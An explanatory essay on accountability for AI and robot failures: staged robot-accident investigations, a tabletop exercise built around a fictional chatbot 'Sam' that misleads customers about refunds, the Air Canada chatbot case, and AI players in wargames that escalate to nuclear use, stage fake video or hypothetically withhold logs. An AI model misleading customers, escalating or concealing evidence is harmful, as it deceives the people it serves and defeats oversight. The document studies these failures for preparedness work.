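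*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes the project's plan to stage three accidents, involving a care robot, a toy robot and an autonomous vehicle. Some volunteers would play the injured people and the witnesses, and others would investigate. Covid-19 then closed the laboratory. During the lockdown, Webb, Dumitru and colleagues tried out the care-robot story in online interviews, with participants playing witnesses who arrive after an older woman's fall (*Role-Play as Responsible Robotics*, 2021).

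The team finally staged that accident in Bristol, as a pilot in April 2022 and in full that July. In the pilot, only the volunteer playing the injured resident knew the whole story. The two investigators inspected the scene, questioned the witnesses and read the robot's log. RoboTIPS reports that the investigators in both versions correctly worked out what part the robot played. Winfield kept the pilot's findings secret so that he could reuse the story. The project announced a full report on the July investigation, but its *publications and useful links* page does not list one, so the reported success is hard for outsiders to assess.

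In June 2023, the team investigated a case about a girl's unhealthy attachment to a robot dog whose behaviour changed because of a software virus. For ethical and practical reasons, it staged only the investigation, not the harm to the girl. The team had planned to use an autonomous vehicle in the third accident but used a powered exoskeleton instead. The Responsible Technology Institute's *Successful accident investigation for RoboTIPS project* (2024) gives the date as 21 February 2024.

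### Did Paul push Mike?

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a fictional accident involving an exoskeleton, a motorised frame that helps its wearer lift things. A warehouse worker called Paul is wearing it when he gets into a scuffle with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Mike says Paul used the machine's strength to push him, which Paul denies.

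Paul then goes back to work unsupervised, although his manager has advised him to take a break. A box falls on his face and knocks him unconscious. He later says that the exoskeleton stopped responding and kept him from protecting himself. His manager thinks he was upset and made a wrong movement.

The log was supposed to record the exoskeleton's elbow movements and the signals from Paul's muscles that controlled it, but an unplanned fault on the day kept it from recording the muscle signals. The investigators saw no movement of the exoskeleton's arms at the time of the scuffle, which suggested that Paul might not have pushed Mike. Without the muscle signals, they could not be confident, and Mike's accusation remained unresolved.

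The investigators were much surer about the falling box. Every reading in the log had dropped to zero, so they concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power. They were right, as the organisers had deliberately disconnected it. The paper calls the record "clear and unambiguous evidence", but this is too strong, since it also acknowledges that a row of zeros could mean the recorder had failed. The team proposed adding a regular "heartbeat" entry to show that the robot was on and working.

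Without the log, the manager's explanation would have been difficult to rebut, because witnesses could confirm that Paul had ignored advice and broken a safety rule. The power failure also left the manufacturer to explain why the exoskeleton could freeze while its wearer was holding a heavy box. The investigators recommended a fail-safe to prevent this and an alarm for failed muscle sensors. They also said an instruction to stop work should be mandatory.

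### What nobody can establish without a log

The fictional care-robot case in the 2020 plan shows how a log can change who has to answer for an accident. An older woman, Rose, climbs on a chair and falls, and her robot does not call for help. Witnesses can establish that she was not wearing her alarm bracelet. A paramedic sees the robot moving aimlessly but cannot tell why.

In the plan's version of events, the log shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the home's central hub and that its sensors were giving bad data. It had also asked aloud for help with the connection, which Rose probably did not understand. The investigators conclude that the repeated disinfecting required by the retirement complex had almost certainly damaged the sensors. The complex would therefore have to explain its cleaning rules, and the manufacturer would have to explain why the robot reported a technical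 fault to Rose instead of an engineer. Without the log, the investigators might have stopped once they learned that Rose had forgotten her bracelet.

Witnesses and documents can usually show whether somebody ignored an instruction or skipped a check. They are much less likely to show what an AI system detected, when it warned its user, or whether the person or the machine started a movement. If nobody recorded those facts, a court order to disclose evidence cannot recover them. This accountability gap can leave the nearest person with the blame because that person's actions are the only ones anyone saw.

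A log also cannot establish whether somebody behaved reasonably or ought to pay. In hindsight, the exoskeleton investigators thought they should have read the log before the interviews so they could ask better questions. But they warned that a log can be persuasive and misleading because it gives only part of the story. They found the data hard to interpret, and their team had no exoskeleton expert.

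UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* reports that Winfield and Jirotka wanted the law to require recorders in all robots. In 2022 the project published a first draft of an open standard, which covered only what data to store and in what format. Manufacturers can use such a standard for free, but publishing it does not oblige them to.

Even if a robot keeps a good log, investigators may not be able to get it. According to the 2020 plan, Rose's family would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill, and Britain had no specialist body to investigate accidents with such robots. Under the plan, independent investigators would work alongside a senior engineer from the manufacturer and a manager from the accident site. The engineer and the manager would each know things the others needed, but either might have to find fault with their own employer.

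The plan also separated investigation from blame, as aviation does. Under aviation rules, information that safety investigators collect cannot be used to punish people or support legal claims, which encourages witnesses to speak openly. If investigators of robot accidents worked under the same rule, an injured person would need a separate right to obtain the log for a lawsuit.

The staged accidents do not measure how much a log improves an investigation. The two investigators of the exoskeleton accident had one day and a cooperative manufacturer, and they were led by Carl Macrae, who had helped write the 2020 plan. The organisers had chosen the cause of the falling box, so they knew there was something to find. RoboTIPS did not report having two teams investigate the same accident, one with the log and one without it. A future experiment could make that comparison and show each team's findings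 to mock jurors, to see whether the missing log changes whom they blame.

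## A one-hour exercise for an organisation that uses AI

An organisation that has bought an AI product can rehearse the product's failure in an hour, with a few colleagues and a set of slides. It doesn't need the working machine, staged witnesses and full day that the investigators of the exoskeleton accident had. *Test your scenario* (2026), a kit from the Australian government's National Artificial Intelligence Centre, contains three tabletop exercises for this purpose.

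### How the hour works

In the first exercise, a chatbot called Sam makes a business more efficient but starts giving customers misleading information. In the second, an AI tool that screens job applicants raises concerns about discrimination. In the third, "The winning application", staff use generative AI to draft a grant application that contains inaccurate citations and claims. The guide warns that players may minimise the problem because the outcome was good.

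Three to five people take part, including a facilitator, who does not have to be senior or an expert. Beforehand, they read the six practices in the National Artificial Intelligence Centre's voluntary *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025). The practices include making a specific person accountable for every AI system and making sure people can pause it or shut it down. Players first see the scenario on the day.

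In the first 10 minutes, the facilitator introduces the session and reads out the scenario. The group then discusses its response for 10 minutes. Over the next 30 minutes, the facilitator adds injects one at a time. In the last 10 minutes, the group picks up to three priority problems and agrees on one to three actions that it could realistically make progress on within a few months. The guide gives no results from organisations that have used the kit, so outsiders can judge the kit only by its design.

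### Which policy, who owns it and where is it?

The most useful part of the guide is its advice that if a player says "We would check the policy", the facilitator should ask which policy, who owns it and where it is recorded.

Each question can expose a different gap. When asked which policy she means, the player may realise that the company has privacy and returns policies but none on chatbots. When asked who owns it, she may name someone who left last year. When asked where it is, she may remember an email that nobody else received. Her first answer sounded like a plan because "we" and "the policy" did not commit anyone to anything. The sentence "HHS is the lead agency" had the same weakness before Crimson Contagion.

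The questions work equally well on the claim "We would switch it off". ISACA (2026), an association for people who work in IT audit, security and governance, polled more than 3,400 of them. Of these, 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system in a security incident, and 20% did not know who would be responsible if an AI system caused serious harm. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports that 39% did not know whether they had a documented process for shutting AI down, and ISACA's *The AI security gap* reports that only 12% had one that their organisation tested regularly. ISACA sells training in this field and so could benefit from these findings, but its respondents are the people most likely to know the answers.

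### Sam promises a refund

The retailer, injects and answers in this example are fictional and do not come from the kit. The kit's slides have their own injects, which the centre asks facilitators to use as written.

An online furniture shop with 60 staff pays a vendor $1,000 a month for Sam, an AI system that answers customers day and night. A customer complains that Sam told her she could return a $1,400 clearance sofa within 60 days for a full refund. The shop does not let customers return clearance items just because they have changed their minds. The players are the general manager, the head of customer service, the IT lead and the finance manager, and the office manager facilitates.

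In the first discussion, they agree to refund the customer and ask the vendor to fix Sam. The facilitator asks who checks Sam's answers. The head of customer service and the IT lead each think the other's team does.

Twenty minutes into the hour, participants learn from the first inject that there have been 11 similar complaints over the past 27 days. Different staff had handled them and treated each as a misunderstanding.

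The second inject, at minute 28, moves the story to 6 p.m. on a Friday. Sam is still promising refunds. The IT lead has boarded a five-hour flight, so the facilitator asks her to stop talking, and the others discover that only she has the login.

At minute 35 they learn that the vendor deletes chats after 30 days. They think they have three days to save the oldest ones. Then the head of customer service points out that people chat to Sam before they buy and complain after the sofa arrives, so some of the chats have probably gone.

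At minute 43 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, the consumer regulator, asks how many customers received the wrong answer, when the company first knew and what it did.

The general manager could not defend the company against a claim of misleading conduct by replying that it bought a reputable product in good faith. The Australian Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025) explains that a business can break the prohibition on misleading conduct even if it acted honestly and reasonably. Some people consulted worried that this would discourage small businesses from using AI, because chatbots sometimes make things up. The Treasury decided that this was no reason to revisit the rule, since businesses must make sure their technology is fit for purpose.

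### Scoring the answers

Players can turn this discussion into a list of gaps by filling in a grid, which is an addition to the kit. Each row is a duty, and the columns cover whether the company has named someone to carry it out, whether that person has the power and the information to do so, and whether the company could later prove what it did. A cell passes only if a player can name the person, point to the authority or say where the record is, so "I think so" fails. These are the shop's fictional answers.

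| Duty | Person named? | Has the power? | Has the information? | Can prove what was done? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the fault | **No.** IT and customer service each relied on the other | Yes. Any employee can report an error | **No.** Nobody compares complaints with chats | **No.** There is no incident log |
| Switch Sam off | Yes. The IT lead | **No.** Only she has the login, and she is on a plane | Yes. The manual gives the steps | Yes. The system logs each shutdown |
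| Tell customers | Yes. The head of customer service | Yes. She can email customers without approval | **No.** Nobody can list who got the wrong answer | Yes. The email system keeps copies |
| Preserve records | **No.** Nobody had considered it | **No.** Nobody knows how to stop the deletion | **No.** Nobody knew about the 30-day limit | **No.** The shop has no copies |
| Compensate | **No.** Finance and customer service each expected the other to decide | Yes. The general manager can approve any payment | **No.** Nobody can check what Sam promised each customer | Yes. The accounts show every refund and voucher |
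| Answer to the regulator | Yes. The general manager | Yes. She can speak for the company | **No.** Nobody knows when staff first noticed | **No.** Nobody wrote down the decisions |

Thirteen of the 24 cells fail. Five lack information, three lack a name, three lack proof and two lack power. The shop could therefore appoint someone to every duty and still be unable to tell the regulator how many customers Sam had misled.

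The number of failed cells in a table row does not show how urgent the problem is. The row for switching Sam off has only one failed cell, but Sam makes new promises every hour until somebody fixes that gap. The row for preserving records fails in every column, and the task becomes harder each day. Losing records also affects other rows, because the shop needs the chats to find the customers and work out what it owes them.

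The rows broadly match the advice in *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), which lists nine topics for a response policy, including who makes decisions during an incident, who is accountable for the response, and how to keep a reliable chain of custody for the affected systems and data. Brennen, who works at In-Q-Tel, a US technology investor that runs its own 60-minute AI role-play, adds that every AI system needs a short-term containment plan before anyone uses it, because finding the cause of a failure can take weeks. For Sam, the plan might be to let it keep answering questions about delivery times but send every refund question to a person.

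A larger organisation might add a row for telling the board. *The Board's Role in an AI Incident* (Brown, 2026) recommends that exercises for directors test what triggers a warning to the board.

### From failed cells to actions

Suppose the shop holds its exercise on 1 February 2027. In the last ten minutes, the players agree on these actions:

- By 5 February, the general manager will give two more managers the login. One of them will switch Sam off and on again outside office hours, without help from the IT lead.
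- By 12 February, the IT lead will get written agreement from the vendor to pause deletion on request and send a searchable copy of all chats each week. She will be responsible for keeping the copies.
- By 26 February, the head of customer service will start checking a weekly sample of chats and all complaints against the shop's policies. She will keep a log of each fault, when staff noticed it and what they decided.

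The new logins would fix one failed cell. The vendor's agreement would fix six: the whole row on records and the cells missing information about whom to tell and what to pay. The weekly check and the log would fix five, three for noticing the fault and two for answering the regulator. The general manager can settle the remaining question, who decides on compensation, before the session ends.

These actions would help with the next fault, but they would not recover chats the vendor had already deleted. Each action produces something a colleague can check on the due date, such as a shutdown in the system's log or the first file of chats. The guide tells facilitators to circulate a short summary afterwards but does not suggest a date for checking progress, and the lessons of Exercise Cygnus show what can happen when nobody checks it.

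### The Air Canada chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot had told a passenger. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and the chatbot told Moffatt that people who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights and applied in time, but Air Canada refused because another page on its website ruled out applications after travel.

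Air Canada argued that it could not be held liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". If he had accepted that argument, Moffatt would have had no remedy. Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it.

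He also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the right answer elsewhere, because Air Canada had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees.

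Air Canada's trouble with evidence resembles the failed cells in the shop's grid. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. The airline did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, and relied on contract terms without supplying them. It also gave no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been. Rivers inferred that any such evidence would not have helped the airline, and used the figure its staff had given Moffatt by telephone. Air Canada presumably had its own contract and fares, so it only needed to find and submit them.

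The case also shows how long a company can take to notice a fault. Moffatt first applied for the refund on 17 November 2022. On 8 February 2023, three days after receiving the screenshot, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The decision does not record when the airline fixed the chatbot or whether it contacted other passengers who got the same answer.

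The furniture shop could be in a weaker legal position than Air Canada was. Moffatt had to prove negligence, so evidence of careful testing might have helped the airline, but it would not defeat a claim of misleading conduct in Australia.

A warning that the chatbot can make mistakes may not be enough either, because a customer cannot tell from a general warning which of Sam's answers to doubt. The Treasury advises businesses to make the limits of their AI clear to consumers, and Woolworths, Australia's largest supermarket chain, tells users that its chatbot Olive may be wrong. The University of Sydney's *Woolworths AI agent rambled about its mother* (2026), which discusses pricing errors by Olive, points out that this warning fits awkwardly with promoting the chatbot as a trusted source. The Air Canada decision mentions no such warning, so it does not settle how much protection one would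 give.

### Bringing in the other side

The guide suggests inviting staff, executives and board members, all from the same organisation. It asks them to consider what controls apply to a vendor's product, and tells the facilitator to redirect anyone who simply blames the vendor. This keeps attention on the organisation's own duties, but nobody in the room can say what the vendor would do. Nobody speaks for the customers or acts as an opposing lawyer.

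Suppose the furniture shop repeats the exercise before carrying out its actions, and this time invites someone from the vendor. Her fictional answers, which she supports with the vendor's terms of service, change five cells from fail to pass.

| Cell | Without the vendor | With the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Switch Sam off: power | Only the IT lead can do it | The vendor's night desk will do it if any manager rings |
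| Preserve records: power | Nobody knows how to stop the deletion | The vendor will pause it on written request |
| Preserve records: information | Nobody knew about the 30-day limit | The vendor explains the limit and reveals a 90-day backup |
| Tell customers: information | Nobody can list who got the wrong answer | The vendor can search the chats and supply email addresses |
| Compensate: information | Nobody can check what Sam promised | The vendor can supply the full text |

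Then the general manager says that the vendor should pay for the refunds. The vendor's representative replies that Sam was quoting an old returns policy that the shop had uploaded and never removed.

The grid now needs a seventh row, for recovering the cost from the vendor. The shop may have the power to do so. The Treasury gives the example of a small business that pays $1,000 a month for a chatbot that misleads its customers. The business is liable to them, but it can seek a remedy from the supplier if the malfunction made the product unfit for purpose. This protection generally covers business purchases under $100,000. But the shop has not chosen anyone to make the claim, does not know whether the old policy caused the error, and kept no record of what it uploaded. The new row has three failed cells, bringing the total to 11 out of 28.

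The vendor's visit also changes what the shop should do first. Anyone can now phone at night to have Sam switched off, so keeping a record of every document the shop gives Sam is more urgent than adding extra logins.

A player acting as a customer would raise different problems. She might not have taken a screenshot, and at night she might only be able to contact the shop through Sam. The Treasury cites a 2023 survey in which only 23% of consumers with a problem were able to resolve it directly with the business. It also says people misled by an AI assistant may struggle to get evidence of how it worked, partly because companies consider that information commercially valuable. The shop could help by letting customers email themselves a copy of each chat.

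A lawyer for the customer would challenge the cells that had passed. The shop's accounts show that it sent her a $200 voucher, but not that she accepted it as a settlement. Air Canada apparently tried to have a $200 coupon deducted from what it owed Moffatt, but he denied accepting it and the airline had no evidence that he had. If the lawyer joined the original exercise, the shop's proof of compensation would fail too, and the count would rise from 13 to 14. Colleagues in a no-blame discussion would probably not press the point that far. The facilitator can give the finance manager the lawyer's role for the last inject, with instructions to accept nothing without a document.

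## How far the findings of an exercise can be trusted

An exercise's findings depend partly on its setup. The furniture shop had fewer failed cells when the vendor took part, and would have had more with a customer's lawyer in the room, although the shop itself was the same each time. Researchers have often studied whether exercises make people feel prepared, but much less often whether people then perform better or whether the gaps an exercise exposes are the ones that matter.

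### Confidence and later performance

Evaluators of training often use the Kirkpatrick model, which has four levels: whether participants liked the training, what they learned, whether they later behaved differently, and whether their organisation got better results. Most of the evidence on exercises covers only the first two levels.

Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues reviewed 86 studies in *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (2017). Straight after an exercise, participants knew more about emergency plans and felt more competent and confident. Only a few of the studies reported any long-term effect on people's work or on the response to a real emergency.

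The evidence on cyber exercises is weaker. Angafor, Yevseyeva and He (2020), in *Game‐based learning*, concluded from their review that tabletops improve response teams' awareness, understanding and preparation. But Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2024), in *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises*, examined 14 papers, only two of which were in the earlier review. Just three of the 14 dealt with assessing participants. Six evaluated the exercise itself, mostly through discussions and surveys, and none of those six reported a specific research method. None of the evaluations they describe tracked how participants performed in a real attack.

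Reddin, Bang and Miles (2021), in *Evaluating Simulations as Preparation for Health Crises like CoVID-19*, compared past exercises with the World Health Organization's framework for designing exercises. This comparison can show whether an exercise was well designed, but not whether it improved anything. They warn that a poor exercise may create a false sense of security. They also describe a 2010 British exercise on foot-and-mouth disease, with more than 600 participants, that produced several of the same lessons as the 2001 epidemic.

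Newer studies still rely mainly on what participants say about themselves. In *Managing infectious mass casualty incidents in port environments* (2026), 17 people rated their own skills before and after a field exercise, and the ratings rose in five of six areas. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* (2024) reports that more than 85% of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia felt better prepared after a tabletop exercise. *Evaluation of a cross-border field simulation exercise* (2024) reports on two surveys, one soon after a 2019 exercise on the border between Kenya and Tanzania and one three years later. In the first, 57% of respondents thought their organisation was better prepared, and in the second, 46% did. The surveys were anonymous and only 57 people answered the second one, so the researchers could not tell whether anyone had changed their mind.

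Better evidence is scarce partly because large emergencies are rare, as Savoia and colleagues (2014) point out in *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises*. With so few events, researchers can do little statistical testing of what leads to a good response.

### Two exercises before the Manchester bombing

In March 2017, health services in Manchester rehearsed a new plan for sharing out large numbers of casualties among hospitals. Exercise Elsa was a one-day tabletop for 108 people, mainly commanders. A week later, in Exercise Socrates, ambulance and hospital staff used the plan in real time on 187 simulated casualties. On 22 May a suicide bomber killed 22 people at Manchester Arena, and the services used the plan in response.

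In *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020) surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to terrorist attacks in Britain, 79 of them in Manchester. The 36 who had recently taken part in an exercise felt better prepared by their training than the other 50 felt by theirs. But the two groups rated their own performance similarly, averaging 4.06 and 3.94. Of the 18 perceptions the researchers compared, only those of personal training differed by a statistically significant amount.

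The exercises may still have helped. Interviewees said that some colleagues who had missed the exercises relied on those who had attended, which would have narrowed the difference between the groups. One responder had learned to keep operating theatre space free for head injuries and believed that this saved lives. But the paper's claim to provide "strong objective evidence" goes too far, because the staff were judging themselves. Several of the researchers also worked for Public Health England, which had helped test the plan. Records of how long patients waited for a scan or an operation would have been more objective.

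Of the 28 respondents who had attended Socrates, 24 said it had made a difference to their ability to respond, compared with 5 of the 13 who had attended Elsa. These groups are small and eight people belonged to both, but the result suggests that practising a task helps more than talking about it.

After the bombing, 89% of people who had taken part in an exercise understood how their organisation would deal with the limitations in its plan, compared with 62% of the others. This result bears more directly on accountability, because people who know what is supposed to change are better able to ask later whether it has.

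### Do exercises find the right gaps?

Finding gaps in plans and procedures was among the organisational benefits that the 86 health studies reported most often, but participants may be less convinced that exercises do this well. In *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness* (2014), which covers exercises in Asia, the Middle East and Africa, participants gave their lowest ratings to how well the exercises identified key gaps.

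A review for the US National Academies provides a rough check on tabletop findings. In *Public Health Emergency Operations Coordination*, Patel (2019) examined when health agencies should open an emergency operations centre, using 64 reports, three-quarters of them about real events. Patel gave tabletop reports low priority because they "are not based on real experience or simulations", and planned to use one only if it raised a relevant point missing from the other reports. None did. The themes they covered had also come up in real emergencies and larger exercises, which is mildly reassuring about the tabletops' accuracy.

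Pandemic exercises have a mixed record. Scientific American's *Two Decades of Pandemic War Games Failed to Account for Donald Trump* reports that they predicted leaky travel bans, shortages of medical equipment, disorganisation, misinformation and a scramble for vaccines. They did not predict the shortage of diagnostic tests or national leaders who rejected the advice of public health specialists. The second omission matters for accountability because a plan may give a health agency the duty to advise without anyone having considered what happens if leaders reject its advice.

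### What four runs can and cannot rule out

Suppose a gap has a 30% chance of appearing in any one run of an exercise, and so a 70% chance of not appearing. If the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances in another, the probability that the gap appears in none of four runs is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. An organisation would need nine runs to bring that below 5%.

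In practice, an organisation doesn't know the 30% figure, only that it held four runs and never saw the gap. The usual way to work out how common the gap could still be is to find the rate, *p*, at which four misses in a row would happen just 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)⁴ = 0.05 gives a *p* of about 53%. At 95% confidence, then, four runs without seeing the gap are compatible with a gap that arises in up to about half of all runs.

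| Independent runs | Chance that all of them miss a gap that appears in 30% of runs | Highest rate still plausible if no run shows the gap (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 95% |
| 4 | 24% | 53% |
| 9 | 4% | 28% |
| 30 | Less than 0.01% | 10% |

The same reasoning applies to a gap that appears every time. In all four runs of RAND's Robot Insurgency, players doubted that the government could shut down the dangerous machines. If those runs were independent, the doubt would arise in at least 47% of runs of that exercise with similar players, again at 95% confidence. The figure does not apply to real emergencies.

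However, repeated runs of an exercise are rarely independent. A team that plays twice remembers its first answers, so the second run mostly tests whether it retained the lesson. Even if the players are new each time, they receive the same facts from the same designer.

In an invented example, a hospital has two equally plausible scenarios about its AI scribe. In one, the vendor has gone bankrupt, and 60% of groups discover that no one else holds the recordings. In the other, the briefing describes a helpful vendor, and no group finds the gap. Across both scenarios, groups find it in 30% of runs. If the hospital tosses a coin before each of four runs to choose the scenario, the chance of missing the gap is 24%, as before. If it tosses the coin once and plays the same scenario four times, the chance rises to 51%. More runs of that scenario cannot bring the chance below 50%, because half the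 time the hospital will have picked the one in which no group finds the gap.

An organisation that can run an exercise four times should therefore usually vary the scenario, the players and the facilitator between runs. Repeating one scenario makes sense when the aim is to make a comparison, such as between two drafts of a plan.

Software can make it easier to repeat an exercise with human players. Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2026), in *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education*, describe a platform that delivers injects automatically, records what each team does, and can run up to 100 teams at once. Between October 2024 and March 2026 they used it for 25 exercises with 743 trainees. Most trainees were students, who can show where a plan's wording misleads people but not which official would answer the phone. Eleven of the 25 exercises rehearsed the same kind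 of event, the loss of a mobile device.

### Who writes the facts

Exercise designers choose which problems the players consider. Vykopal and colleagues found that designers who didn't find out what trainees needed tended to cover topics that interested the designers. The researchers recommend starting from incident reports or conversations with the people concerned, and having a second designer who can challenge the first.

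Designers who start from old reports may test for gaps that everybody already knows about. Svante Edzén proposed an alternative in 2014, which the 2024 review by Vykopal and colleagues summarises. He argued that designers make messy problems too tidy before players see them. He wanted participants to bring their own unsolved problems and work out during the exercise exactly what the problem was. A nurse who uses an AI scribe every day might bring one that no consultant would think of. But each group then plays a different exercise, so nobody can count how often a given gap appears.

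### Who is missing, and who keeps quiet

Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, reviewed 15 studies and found that when organisations were missing from an exercise, the other participants made wrong assumptions about what those organisations did and could do. The vendor's absence led players at the furniture shop to find gaps that did not exist, but players elsewhere might wrongly assume that an absent vendor has a night desk, and so overlook a real gap.

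People can also attend an exercise and say little. One of the 15 studies, which drew on 31 tabletops, observed that some participants are less comfortable making mistakes depending on who sits with them. It recommended small groups of people with similar levels of responsibility, who then share their conclusions with everyone. Another study found that separating people by role left some groups unable to answer certain questions. For accountability gaps, a sensible compromise is to ask junior staff separately who would switch the system off, compare their answer with their manager's, and record any disagreement as a finding.

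The studies behind this advice are mostly organisers' reflections on their own exercises. Only two of the 15 contained adequate information on every point that Chambers and colleagues used to judge quality, so the advice is based more on experience than on testing.

Low stakes change behaviour too. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, argue that wargames give players a strong bias towards action that real life does not. A manager in a tabletop exercise can quickly suspend the company's main product because she loses no customers and won't have to defend the decision to the board. In a real incident, she might delay. Exercises are therefore likely to be better at showing that someone lacks the authority to act than that someone has it but would be afraid to use it.

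Designers can raise the stakes a little by giving the manager a sales target, requiring her to sign a written order that her real superior will read, or having a player act as the angry customer. None of these reproduces the fear of losing a job, and the signed order makes honest mistakes less likely to be forgiven.

### How a facilitator can create or hide a gap

According to a 2019 study covered by the 2024 review, facilitators can harm a group's progress by doing something they should not (an error of commission) or by failing to do something they should (an error of omission). If a facilitator asks, "Wouldn't you ring the regulator at this point?", the group will probably agree and be recorded as having known its duty. If she lets "legal would handle that" pass unquestioned, legal will be recorded as responsible when there may be no one there with that duty.

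Vykopal and colleagues value facilitators because they can draw out disagreement and slow down a group that agrees too soon. But a facilitator who pushes for disagreement may produce more of it than the group would have had on its own. One of the studies that Chambers and colleagues reviewed suggested that facilitators be less involved when the aim is to see how people perform unaided.

The after-action report should record the facilitator's prompts as well as the group's answers, because identifying a reporting deadline unprompted is a different result from identifying it after the facilitator raised it. The World Health Organization's framework, as Reddin and colleagues summarise it, also recommends an outside lead evaluator where possible, with help from someone inside the organisation. That arrangement would have suited Crimson Contagion, because HHS ran the exercise and then recommended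 more authority for itself.

### AI systems as players

AI players could solve the shortage of runs. League and Dawson, of the US Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, note that AI players can repeat an exercise hundreds of times in hours, whereas human players might need months to complete dozens of runs. Researchers can also hold an AI player's background and information constant, which they cannot do with a person.

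Running the same model more times does not remove its bias. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer. In their Napoleonic wargames, the model playing France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game, apparently repeating history rather than responding to the situation. A model playing a company after an AI failure might likewise repeat what companies did in famous scandals.

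The instructions given to players can also affect the outcome. League and Dawson simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, both played by AI. The states avoided war when they could set their own goals, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Telling that side to settle the dispute on its own terms led to nuclear use. An earlier study by Kenneth Payne had found tactical nuclear use in 95% of its simulations. League and Dawson suspect that the goals written into a game explain such results better than the models' own tendencies, but they acknowledge that they ran each version too few times to be sure.

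*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 wargame in which 15 NATO defence attachés and other senior military representatives faced a Russia played by ChatGPT. In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard, and the game covered about 24 hours in five turns. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged video footage. These moves divided the attachés between those who wanted to press on and those who feared a defeat in public opinion. A good opponent in an accountability exercise should cause similar arguments.

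The attachés and outside experts on Russia also found the AI too rational. It never made a direct nuclear threat or acted out of wounded pride, partly because its instructions penalised escalation and contained nothing about the personality of Russia's leader. The attachés and experts also complained that the AI often failed to explain why it had chosen one action over another. Wolfe recommends making it list the alternatives it rejected, but a plausible explanation given afterwards may not describe how the AI reached its decision.

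The model in that game was already old when the report appeared, and a newer one might play Russia more convincingly, but the designers would still have to decide how reckless to make it. Both wargames suggest that an AI player's behaviour depends heavily on such choices. If designers have an AI play a developer that is hiding evidence, a hundred runs can show how regulators might cope with concealment, but not how likely a real developer is to conceal evidence.

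Realism matters less when the aim is to find a missing power or duty. If an AI player refuses to hand over its logs and a lawyer confirms that no law requires it to, the gap is real even if the refusal was unrealistic. Organizers can therefore reasonably use AI players to search many scenarios for possible gaps, then have people who hold the real jobs play through the few that look serious.

### What courts have said about candid reports

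A court can order a company to produce the record of an exercise, even if the facilitator promised the players confidentiality, and the record can then become evidence that the company knew of a danger. Legal privilege gives stronger protection because it lets a client withhold communications made to get legal advice, and often documents prepared for a lawsuit. The leading cases concern accidents, data breaches and routine safety reviews, but their reasoning is easy to apply to AI exercises.

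The closest case is *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), in which an injured ship's worker asked for the minutes of safety meetings held before his accident. The company argued that disclosure would discourage honest self-criticism, but a US federal appeals court refused to recognise a privilege for routine safety reviews. It reasoned that companies have many other reasons to hold these reviews, including avoiding lawsuits, and would rarely stop because a claimant might read the results.

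Sending the report to a lawyer may not protect it from disclosure either. In *Waugh v. British Railways Board* (1979), a widow wanted the internal report on the collision that had killed her husband. The report was marked for the board's solicitor, but it was also meant to help prevent further accidents. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ordered the board to disclose it because preparing for litigation had not been its dominant purpose. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A law firm had arranged the work, but the court ordered disclosure because the bank would have needed a similar report anyway. Most exercises exist to improve safety, so their reports would probably be hard to protect for the same reason.

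Companies have won the right to withhold records when they kept ordinary investigation separate from preparation for litigation. After a data breach at the retailer Target, one team carried out an ordinary investigation while another helped the company's lawyers prepare for litigation. In 2015 a federal court in Minnesota let Target withhold most of the second team's disputed records. By analogy, a company could withhold its lawyer's advice on what an exercise means for its liability, but not the finding that nobody can suspend a customer's account at night.

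Privilege also protects communications, not the facts in them, as the US Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). A claimant who never sees the report can still question the head of operations under oath about whether she knew before the accident that no one was on duty.

### Why a written finding can also help the defence

In a negligence case, a claimant generally has to show that the harm was foreseeable and that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. A written finding from an exercise makes foreseeability easier to show. But ignorance alone does not protect a company that never held an exercise, because courts also consider what a reasonable company would have foreseen.

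A finding also doesn't prove that the company failed to take reasonable care. An exercise may produce 20 gaps, and a company with limited money can reasonably begin with the five most dangerous. If it recorded that choice and its reasons, the record is evidence of care. The worst document for the defence is one that describes a serious danger and proposes a cheap remedy, with no record of any response. In many American states, knowingly disregarding a danger can also lead to punitive damages on top of compensation.

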